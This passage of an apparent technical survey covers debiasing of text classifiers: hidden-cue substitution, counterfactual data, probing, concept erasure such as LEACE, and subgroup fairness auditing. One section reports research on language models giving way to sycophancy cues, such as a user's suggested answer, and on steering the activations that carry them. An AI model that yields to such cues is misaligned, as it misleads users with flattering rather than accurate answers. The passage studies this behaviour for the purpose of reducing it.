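Ravichander and colleagues measured a cue's influence as the share of test pairs on which the prediction agrees with the cue; 0.5 means no influence and 1 means the cue determines every prediction. With ordinary training, the known cue's influence was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts each reduced it to about 0.5 on all six tasks. The table shows the hidden cue's influence, averaged over five runs, and accuracy on pairs that contain neither cue.

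| Task | Hidden cue: ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy without cues: ordinary training | Accuracy without cues: reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Larger sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
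| Synonym or antonym | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Logic | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Common sense | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

The factorization task is the clearest case of bias substitution. Reweighting cut the known cue's influence from 0.98 to 0.50 while the hidden cue's rose from 0.69 to above 0.99. Accuracy without cues stayed at chance, so the classifier had learned nothing about divisibility.

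On the easiest number task, the shift was only 0.06 or 0.07, and product of experts added just 0.02 on sums. Reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing in general did so, but confidence regularization slightly reduced the hidden cue's influence on three of the six tasks. On common sense, that influence fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but the known cue kept an influence of 0.68 and accuracy was still at chance. The method avoided substitution there partly because it removed less of the original bias. On synonyms it overcorrected. The known cue's influence dropped to 0.42, so predictions went against the cue more often than with it.

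### The part played by task difficulty

Ravichander and colleagues attribute the size of the shift to how hard the task is. If the classifier can't learn the core feature, the hidden cue is the only useful information left. The two tasks at chance accuracy fit this explanation well, since reweighting and product of experts pushed the hidden cue's influence to almost 1 on both.

They measured difficulty with *minimum description length*, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and a model that learns as the labels arrive. Factorization needed 16,426 bits for a test set of 16,417 pairs, so each label took about one bit, the same as a coin flip. The easiest number task needed 3,877 bits for a test set of nearly the same size. The measure is much less informative for the English tasks, which needed 461, 477 and 480 bits for 476 pairs each. All three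 took about one bit per label, although the trained classifiers' accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. The logic classifier was almost perfect without cues, yet reweighting raised the hidden cue's influence from 0.64 to 0.90. Like the Waterbirds network that recognised birds on plain grey backgrounds, it had learned the task but still relied on the cue when one was present. The choice of method also matters, since on the same sums the hidden cue's influence was 0.90 with reweighting and 0.63 with product of experts.

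In a second experiment, the known cue was the only planted shortcut. Removing its influence by reweighting raised accuracy on the easiest number task from 86.7% to 95.5%. No other task gained more than 2.5 points, and product of experts lowered accuracy on sums from 85.3% to 69.8%. Bias reduction can help a classifier use an ability that it can learn in training, but it doesn't supply a missing ability.

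Planting the cues makes these measurements possible but limits how well the results generalize. Every label is correct, there are only two shortcuts, and the hidden one is very easy to learn. In natural text, shortcuts may be correlated, so weakening one could weaken another. As with the fences in the cow example, a higher influence score does not necessarily mean that the classifier gives the hidden cue more weight. The scores measure only effects on predictions, and a cue that no longer affects predictions may still be readable in the model's activations. DeBERTa-large, a newer model than BERT, behaved much the same on the three English tasks.

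### Helpers trained on word overlap

On natural text, the same methods do reduce reliance on word overlap when the helper uses hand-written overlap features. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists HANS scores of 69.2% for reweighting, 67.9% for product of experts and 69.1% for confidence regularization, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. It also gives results for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. On pairs with different meanings, reweighting raised accuracy from 23.2% to 50.6%, but confidence regularization lowered it to 19.8%, so a method that works on one test of a shortcut can fail on another test of the same shortcut.

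MiMu, Zhao and colleagues' own method, does not require knowing the cue. It trains one model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. A second model then learns from the first, with some of the positions it attends to randomly masked so that it can't depend on a fixed few words. MiMu scored 70.7% on HANS. On PAWS, it raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings to 54.6% but lowered accuracy on pairs with the same meaning from 85.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain may come from answering "different" more often. HANS and PAWS both test word overlap and would not detect a shift to relying on negation or sentence length, although Zhao and colleagues present MiMu as a remedy for several shortcuts at once.

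In Alavi, product of experts with an overlap helper raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 69.8%, and on the non-entailment half from 20.0% to 58.5%. These averages imply that accuracy on the entailment half fell from about 98% to 81%. Alavi also looked beyond HANS by applying twelve kinds of label-preserving rewrite to ordinary MNLI pairs. The share of predictions that changed after a rewrite rose from 10.9% to 11.8%. This is at most weak evidence of substitution, because the figure averages over all twelve kinds and does not identify a cue whose influence grew.

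### Edits that flip the label

Developers can also change the data instead of the loss. To create *counterfactually augmented data*, people edit an example slightly so that its correct label changes, and the classifier trains on both versions. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" might turn an entailment into a contradiction. Everything the editor left unchanged now appears once with each label, so it should stop predicting either label.

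Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can go wrong. Code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose an input has a shortcut $s$ and two core features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the original data, each of these averages $\mu_s$, $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$ when multiplied by the label. Editors change only $x_1$. In the edited copies, $s$ and $x_2$ are the same as before but the label has the opposite sign, so over the combined data

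$$\mathbb{E}[y\,s] = \tfrac12 \mu_s - \tfrac12 \mu_s = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = \tfrac12 \mu_2 - \tfrac12 \mu_2 = 0 .$$

After the edits, the shortcut no longer correlates with the label, but neither does the unedited core feature. A linear model trained on this data gives both a weight of zero. Joshi and He show that if $x_1$ carries too little of the real signal, the model does worse on new data than one trained without any edits.

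Their experiments on SNLI show the same problem. They sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. Training on edits that only insert words gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for training on ordinary SNLI data. But on edits that changed a negation, the insertion-trained classifier scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the one trained on ordinary data. Training on broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, also improved accuracy on some other types. On a question-answering dataset, training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on all five types tested.

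Human edits can also strengthen a shortcut directly, because editors have their own habits. Most SNLI hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the proportion was higher in the edited data. On pairs that have a negation word but are not contradictions, Joshi and He found that accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The edits also made high word overlap a stronger sign of entailment, but any effect on behaviour was hard to see because both classifiers scored below 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS.

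*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples improves generalization no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The variety of edits seems to matter more. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of training examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI went up.

### Twelve families of rewrite

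Alavi's experiment also suggests that variety helps, here with edits that keep the label instead of flipping it. A language model rewrote MNLI pairs using twelve types of edit, such as raising or lowering word overlap, adding or removing negation, making the hypothesis longer or shorter, and changing names or style. A separate inference model filtered out rewrites that seemed to change the label. Training BERT on all twelve types for 12,000 steps raised its HANS score from 59.0% to 64.7%. Three methods that selected among the types scored between 62.3% and 62.8% with the same number of steps, so selection did not improve on using all twelve.

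The gain is smaller than the overlap helper's, but accuracy on the entailment half of HANS stayed almost unchanged, at about 98%. The gain depended on long training, since 4,000 steps gave only 59.4%. The results do not include ordinary training continued for the same 12,000 steps, so extra training may explain part of the improvement. The rewrites almost never included the kind of pair that HANS tests, a non-entailment with complete word overlap.

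One of the selection methods added families one at a time, starting with longer hypotheses. Training on that family alone lowered the HANS score to 56.6%, and it rose to 62.3% as the method added others. Alavi calls the initial drop a Whac-a-Mole step. Faulty labels could also have contributed, because a second checking model's labels differed from the assigned ones more often for longer hypotheses than for any other family.

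Another selection method looked for shortcuts by comparing sentence pairs that the classifier got wrong with pairs it got confidently right. It did not identify word overlap, the best-known shortcut in this task. Its word counts covered one sentence at a time, but overlap depends on both sentences in a pair. The counts did pick up negation, but the language model that summarized them mostly turned this evidence into vague descriptions of style.

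*UNMASK* (2026) had more success by using a language model to write each candidate cue as a small program that returns true or false for a given input. It then removed the cue from the text and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. This method recovered both word overlap and negation. It also showed that BERT relied on some contradiction cues that had no effect on RoBERTa, which correlations in the training data could not reveal. For a sentiment classifier, none of the candidate cues affected predictions, and debiasing against them didn't help.

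### Current language models

A large language model can attempt these tasks without training on MNLI, and the overlap shortcut can then be much weaker. In Alavi's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from a prompt alone and scored 88.9% on the non-entailment half of HANS, compared with 20.0% for BERT trained on MNLI. It did worse than BERT on ordinary MNLI pairs, scoring 73.8% compared with 84.6%.

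Large language models can also rely on such cues. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that they use word frequency, and that fine-tuning on inference data makes them rely on it more. The fine-tuned models do poorly when frequency points to the wrong answer. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) studies inputs that combine several simple cues, such as high overlap and a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, both of which favour "entailment".

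Training data written by language models instead of crowd workers can also contain shortcuts. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested inference datasets written by three language models and found that classifiers could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. These classifiers did much better on text from other language models than on human-written SNLI, which suggests that different models produce similar cues. A developer who switches to generated data may therefore replace the shortcuts in human-written data with different ones.

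A developer can also correct a known shortcut without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input once for every value of the shortcut. If the task is to infer someone's occupation from a biography and gender is the shortcut, the rewrites change names and pronouns. The final prediction is a weighted average,

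$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the version of the text with shortcut value $s$, $M$ is the language model's predicted probability and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. Matton and colleagues prove that, if the rewrites are exact and the shortcut is independent of the other content within each class, fixed weights rank inputs as well as the best predictor that does not depend on the shortcut. On two text benchmarks and six language models, their full method often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data.

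Like Last Layer Ensemble, the method covers only shortcuts the developer has listed. In the proof, everything else in the text counts as legitimate evidence. If the biographies mention a city that happened to predict the occupation in training, every rewritten copy mentions the same city, so averaging the predictions does not remove the city's influence.

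## Bias that leaves the output but stays in the hidden layers

Researchers use a *probe* to check whether a classifier's activations still record a cue that no longer affects its predictions. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the original model's activations, while the original model stays fixed. For example, a researcher can test whether BERT's activations record word overlap by running many sentence pairs through BERT, labeling each pair by whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and training the probe to predict that label from BERT's vector for the pair.

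A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a large probe can memorize. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech. They also trained probes to predict tags they had assigned to words at random. At one layer, the probes got 97.5% of the real tags right and 91.9% of the random ones. At the lowest layer, they did better on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%).

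Their alternative measures how much work the probe needs. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends Bob the labels in $S$ blocks. With $K$ possible labels, each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, since there is nothing to learn from yet. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the first block holds $t_1$ labels and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks, the total is

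$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations}).$$

This total estimates the minimum description length, which Ravichander and colleagues used to measure task difficulty. It is small when the probe can learn the property from a few examples, which happens when the activations encode the property simply. At ELMo's lowest layer, the total was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random tags, even though the probe was more accurate on the random ones.

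### Cues that become easier to extract

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) applied this measure to BERT models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. FEVER pairs about 180,000 claims with evidence that may support or refute them. They probed for negation words in the hypothesis or claim and, on SNLI and MNLI, also for full word overlap and for hypotheses that are a subsequence of the premise. Half the examples in each probing set had the cue. The score is *compression*, the number of bits needed without any learning divided by $L$, so higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

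They tested product of experts, confidence regularization and *debiased focal loss*, which multiplies each example's ordinary loss by $(1-p_i)^\gamma$, where $p_i$ is again the probability that a biased helper gives to the correct label. With $\gamma = 1$, this is example reweighting without the normalization. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the helper gets right with 95% confidence keeps 0.25% of its weight. Some helpers used hand-written overlap features, and others were weak models, such as the much smaller TinyBERT, which tend to learn little beyond shortcuts. The table gives some results for MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column covers the HANS non-entailments in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order.

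| Training on MNLI | Helper | Compression of overlap labels | Accuracy on HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained BERT) | none | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | none | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Product of experts | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularization | BERT trained on a small sample | 4.6 | 53.2% |
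| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Every method made predictions on HANS less biased but also made overlap easier to extract. For 10,000 balanced labels, the rise in compression from 3.2 to 4.8 would cut the message from about 3,100 bits to 2,100. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the bias reduction, made both overlap cues progressively easier to extract. Probes for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, showed only slight gains after bias reduction, with most differences within the noise, so the change in overlap was not part of a general gain in extractable information.

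Two methods were exceptions to this pattern on SNLI. Confidence regularization and one version of debiased focal loss lowered the compression of overlap labels from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, and still improved accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated robustness with extractability across methods. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. The $\gamma$ experiment is better evidence that stronger bias reduction leaves the cue more extractable, because it varies only one setting within the same method.

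The helper-based methods change how much each example counts, but nothing in their loss penalizes a vector that records the cue. A model might even benefit from recording it, since it could then treat overlapping pairs with more caution than others. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, give a similar explanation, and their own method, DCT, acts on the vectors directly. For each training example, DCT picks some examples with the same label but very different bias and pulls their vectors closer. It also picks an example with a different label but very similar bias and pushes its vector away. If $z_i$ is the vector of example $i$, $S^+$ the set to pull closer and $S^-$ the set to push away, the added loss is

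$$-\frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{j \in S^+} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in S^-} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A TinyBERT helper judges which examples have similar bias, so the developer does not have to name the cue.

DCT lowered the compression of overlap labels on MNLI from 3.29 to 2.79, while reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization raised it to between 3.68 and 4.34. DCT also lowered compression for all the cues tested on all three datasets. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs did not change. A model's predictions can therefore become less biased without the cue becoming easier to extract. But DCT did not come close to erasing the cues, since probes still detected them with 78% to 92% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Overlap also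 remained easier to extract than Mendelson and Belinkov found it in BERT before any training on MNLI.

### Gender in word embeddings

A *word embedding* assigns each word a vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. One way to measure a word's gender bias is to take the direction from "she" to "he" and see how far the word's vector extends along it. The obvious repair removes that part of the vector. If $p$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ a word's vector, the repaired vector is

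$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p .$$

This is called *projection*, and developers also apply it to the activations of reward models. After projection, $p \cdot h' = 0$ for every word, so the measured bias is zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information survives debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words that a standard list marks as gendered, and used an algorithm to sort their vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after. For GN-GloVe, a method that confines gender to one coordinate during training so that a developer can drop it, the figure fell from 100% to 85.6%.

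A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows why. Let the horizontal axis be the gender direction, so $p = (1, 0)$, and suppose the vectors are

- nurse $(-2, 1)$ and receptionist $(-2, 3)$
- captain $(2, -1)$ and mechanic $(2, -3)$.

Projection sets every first coordinate to zero, but the second coordinate is still positive for the first pair and negative for the other. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the words near "nurse" have similar values in many of them. After projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

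Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original bias of 98.3% of the test words before projection and 88.9% after. In GN-GloVe, it recovered 96.5%. These tests use the most biased words in the vocabulary. Some of them, such as "breastfeeding", relate to gender by meaning as well as by stereotype, and no debiasing method could make them indistinguishable by gender without damaging what they mean. The evidence is less extreme for professions, where the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words near it fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after projection.

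### What a guarantee against linear readers covers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* for cases where removing one direction is not enough. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction that classifier uses, and repeats on what is left until no linear classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

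Each round discards some information. When *LEACE* repeated an experiment on removing part of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors, can hide gender about as well as the iterative method while changing the rest of the embedding less.

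In the example, the averages are $(-2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$, so the direction between them is $p = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Projecting it out moves "nurse" and "mechanic" to $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and "receptionist" and "captain" to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Each group now has one word at each of these two points, so no classifier of any kind can tell the groups apart.

LEACE also makes the groups' average vectors equal. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions that vary together with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. This stops every linear reader, meaning any classifier that scores a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Such a reader's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so every group now has the same average score. For any convex loss, replacing the scores within a group by their average cannot raise the expected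 loss. The replacement gives everyone the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear reader.

A nonlinear classifier can use more than group averages. Suppose that after erasure one group is split evenly between $-1$ and $1$ on a line and the other is at $0$. Both groups average zero, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. Real data can also keep information that nonlinear classifiers can use. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models produced for CelebA faces, then measured how well classifiers could still rank the faces by the erased attribute. They used AUROC, the chance that a random face with the attribute gets a higher score than a random face without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier tested on the faces used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new faces, linear classifiers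 scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

The exact 0.5 holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. The guarantee covers a classifier's own output layer if that layer is linear and the eraser sits directly in front of it. If the eraser sits earlier, the nonlinear layers after it can reconstruct the attribute.

### Readable information that the classifier ignores

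A probe can find information that the classifier does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task depended on a property, such as tense, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Mendelson and Belinkov's results are consistent with this, since their debiased models became less likely to follow word overlap even though probes found it more easily.

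Testing whether a model uses information in its hidden layers requires changing the activations and observing the output. In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech from one BERT layer at a time harmed the model most at layer 11, although earlier probing work found the tags easiest to read in lower layers. Erasing it from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no effect, so the model relies on part of speech. But the size of the effect depends on the erasure method, and a cruder one raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also destroyed other useful features.

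*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on seven cues that can sway a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The cues include a remark such as "I think the answer is C", an irrelevant fact, and an invented earlier answer by the model. For each cue, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations separately for prompts where the model gave way to the cue and prompts where it resisted. The difference between the two averages is the cue's direction, and subtracting a multiple of it from the activations should make the model resist more often.

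In five families of tuned models, this recovered between 7% and 20% of the answers the cue had spoiled, at strengths that kept at least 90% of correct answers correct. A random direction recovered less than 5%. Gupta and colleagues then tested whether removing one bias helps with others, using the strength that recovered the most answers, with no limit on damage to correct ones. On Llama, a cue's own direction recovered 29.2% of the spoiled answers and another cue's direction recovered 21.9%. On Qwen, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. Much of the repair therefore carried over to other cues, but no single direction covered every cue.

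Four of the cues have nearly the same direction in Qwen but not in Llama. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for an invented earlier answer point slightly away from each other (cosine −0.25), so subtracting one moves the activations slightly along the other. This could make the second bias worse, though the reported averages do not show whether it did.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues remove parts of the activations in image classifiers instead of whole directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the vector. The method sets to zero the 1% of units whose activity correlates most with the shortcut, then passes the reconstructed vector to the unchanged output layer.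 On skin photographs in which coloured bandages mostly appear beside benign growths, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% with only 25 labelled pictures per group. On Waterbirds it rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. AlexNet, an older network, improved from 38.6% to 52.8% on the skin photographs and from 20.2% to 41.2% on Waterbirds. With the same labels, DFR raised AlexNet's accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.4%.

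Accuracy changed little until over 70% of the units were set to zero. The developer therefore doesn't have to tune the percentage, but it is also hard to tell which units mattered. Ahsan and colleagues measured accuracy only on groups defined by the targeted shortcut, so their results cannot show whether the classifier came to rely more on other cues.

### When leftover information becomes usable

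Refitting the output layer is the simplest way to bring leftover information back into use. In one experiment, *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which were used to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the output layer on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee that gender is linearly unreadable over the whole population, because the gap compares men and women in the same profession, among whom gender can still be readable.

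Further training can turn a weak trace of bias in the hidden layers into a strong influence on the output. Gupta and colleagues found that before alignment tuning, four of five base models gave way to cues at most 4% as often as their tuned versions did. A probe on those base models could still partly predict which user suggestions would sway the tuned model, scoring 0.17 AUROC higher with the suggestion in the prompt than without it. Tuning did more than amplify a direction already stored in the base model, since the base and tuned directions were almost perpendicular. But testing the base model's answers would have given little warning of the later bias. In OLMo, the one family with published intermediate versions, the share of known answers that the model abandoned rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of tuning.

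Someone else's classifier can also learn from the information that remains. Gonen and Goldberg describe a résumé filter built on debiased word embeddings that learns to favour men through other stereotyped words. In the chest X-ray study by He and colleagues, a hospital wants to share its vectors for diagnosis without revealing which patients had a chest tube. A recipient who knows which of its own patients had a tube can train a classifier to predict this and apply it to other patients' vectors. After erasure with LEACE, the AUROC of such a classifier fell from 0.87 to 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis, while that of a linear classifier for collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

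A variant that erases only the differences between tube and no-tube patients within each diagnosis brought the classifier back to 0.87 and left the attacker at 0.77. An older method made the leak worse, raising a neural network's AUROC for the tube by 0.07 to 0.14 above its level on the original vectors. It subtracts the whole average difference between patients with and without a tube, including the part that comes from their different diagnoses. Patients with the same diagnosis don't differ in that part, so subtracting it creates a new difference between them. Because neither LEACE nor the variant stops nonlinear attackers, He and colleagues advise hospitals that face them to use a nonlinear eraser or restrict access to the vectors.

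## Fairness corrections and the groups they leave out

A fairness condition such as equalized odds compares groups listed in advance. A classifier can treat every listed group alike and still mistreat people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

Suppose 400 people apply for a loan, 100 in each combination of sex and colour, where colour is either blue or green. The lender's classifier approves only blue men and green women. Its approval rates are:

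| | Blue | Green | Both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier approves loans for all blue men and green women and rejects all green men and blue women. If the four groups are the same size, men and women are approved at the same rate, and so are blue and green people. The classifier can satisfy equalized odds too, even though it rejects every blue woman, including those who would repay. If half of each group would repay, it approves 50% of the men who would repay and 50% of the women who would, and the same holds for people who would default and for the two colours.

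### Searching for the worst-treated group

Listing every combination of protected attributes quickly becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give $2^{18}$, or 262,144, groups. A developer also cannot demand fairness for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from the protected attributes, such as "blue and female" or a weighted sum above some threshold.

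They also weight each group by its size. Take false positives, meaning people whose true outcome is $Y = 0$ but whose prediction is $\hat Y = 1$. If $g(x) = 1$ marks the members of a group, the violation for that group is $\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)$, where

$$\alpha(g) = \Pr(g(x)=1,\, Y=0), \qquad \beta(g) = \big|\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0) - \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid g(x)=1,\, Y=0)\big| .$$

A classifier passes if no group in the class has a violation above a chosen limit $\gamma$. In the loan example, blue men who would default are an eighth of all applicants, and their false positive rate is 100% against 50% overall, so the violation is $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac12 = 0.0625$. This weighting allows larger gaps for smaller groups. A limit of 0.005 allows a gap of 5 points if the group's true negatives are 10% of the population, but 50 points if they are 1%.

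An *auditor* is an algorithm that searches the class for the worst violation. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a learning problem, and a simplified case shows why. Use approval rates instead of false positives, and suppose the classifier approves half of all applicants. A group with a share $\alpha$ of the applicants has an approval rate of $\tfrac12 + \beta$, so the rate for everyone else must be $\tfrac12 - \alpha\beta/(1-\alpha)$. Now guess "approved" for every member of the group and "rejected" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

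$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12 + \beta\right) + (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12 + \frac{\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right) = \tfrac12 + 2\alpha\beta .$$

For blue men, $\alpha = \tfrac14$ and $\beta = \tfrac12$, which gives 75%. If the group's approval rate is below average, the two guesses are swapped. The group with the worst violation is therefore the one whose membership best predicts the classifier's decisions, and finding it amounts to training a second classifier to predict those decisions from the protected attributes alone.

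Learning theorists call this *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in a given class does, even though no rule may fit the data exactly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this for every dataset, even if the rules only join attributes with "and". The equivalence is also useful in practice, because ordinary methods such as logistic regression often succeed on real data and can serve as auditors. But they aren't guaranteed to succeed, so an auditor that finds nothing may have missed something.

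Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier by alternating between two algorithms. A learner minimizes error plus a penalty for the groups found so far, and an auditor then looks for the worst fairness violation in the average of all the learner's classifiers so far. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. GroupDRO also concentrates on the worst group, but it needs a list of groups to choose from.

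### How much single-attribute corrections miss

The loan example is deliberately extreme. To test whether the problem arises in practice, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) compared their subgroup method with an existing one that equalizes false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. They used four real datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. On three of them, the single-attribute method left much larger subgroup violations than the subgroup method. On the fourth, which concerned law students, it did almost as well.

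However, on every dataset except one about students' course results, the single-attribute correction also reduced unfairness for subgroups, though by less than the subgroup method did. These results are therefore mainly evidence that some unfairness remains, and they give little support to the idea that the correction moves unfairness from the listed groups into their intersections. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, describes subgroup violations as pervasive after reweighting, output adjustments and other common corrections. These experiments can't support such a broad claim, because only one single-attribute correction was audited.

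The loss in accuracy depended on the data. One dataset describes 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict which have high rates of violent crime. Reducing the worst violation from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. For a group whose true negatives are 10% of the data, that means cutting a 26-point gap in false positive rates to under 5 points. In the 2017 experiments, removing the violation completely raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for predicting low crime everywhere. All these results are from the training data, so the violations could be larger in new communities.

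Training also overcorrected along the way. In one run on the crime data, only the shares of white and black residents counted as protected, which left few enough groups to check 400 of them directly. At first, the classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white residents and few black residents. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, so a developer who kept that classifier would have replaced one bias with its opposite. By round 13 the pattern had swung back. The swings then shrank, and the largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 by round 1,301.

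Subgroup search is one of several ways to check a repaired classifier, but it can find only groups defined by recorded attributes. If nobody recorded whether applicants are disabled, the auditor can't group them by disability.

### Toxic comments and identity words

Filters for abusive comments have the same limit, but it applies to words rather than people's attributes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early filters built on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so these figures imply that more than half the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

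To weaken the association, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity terms. They assumed these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset, and they did this separately for short and long texts. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if the added passages had all been long, the network could have learned a new shortcut, treating short texts with an identity term as toxic.

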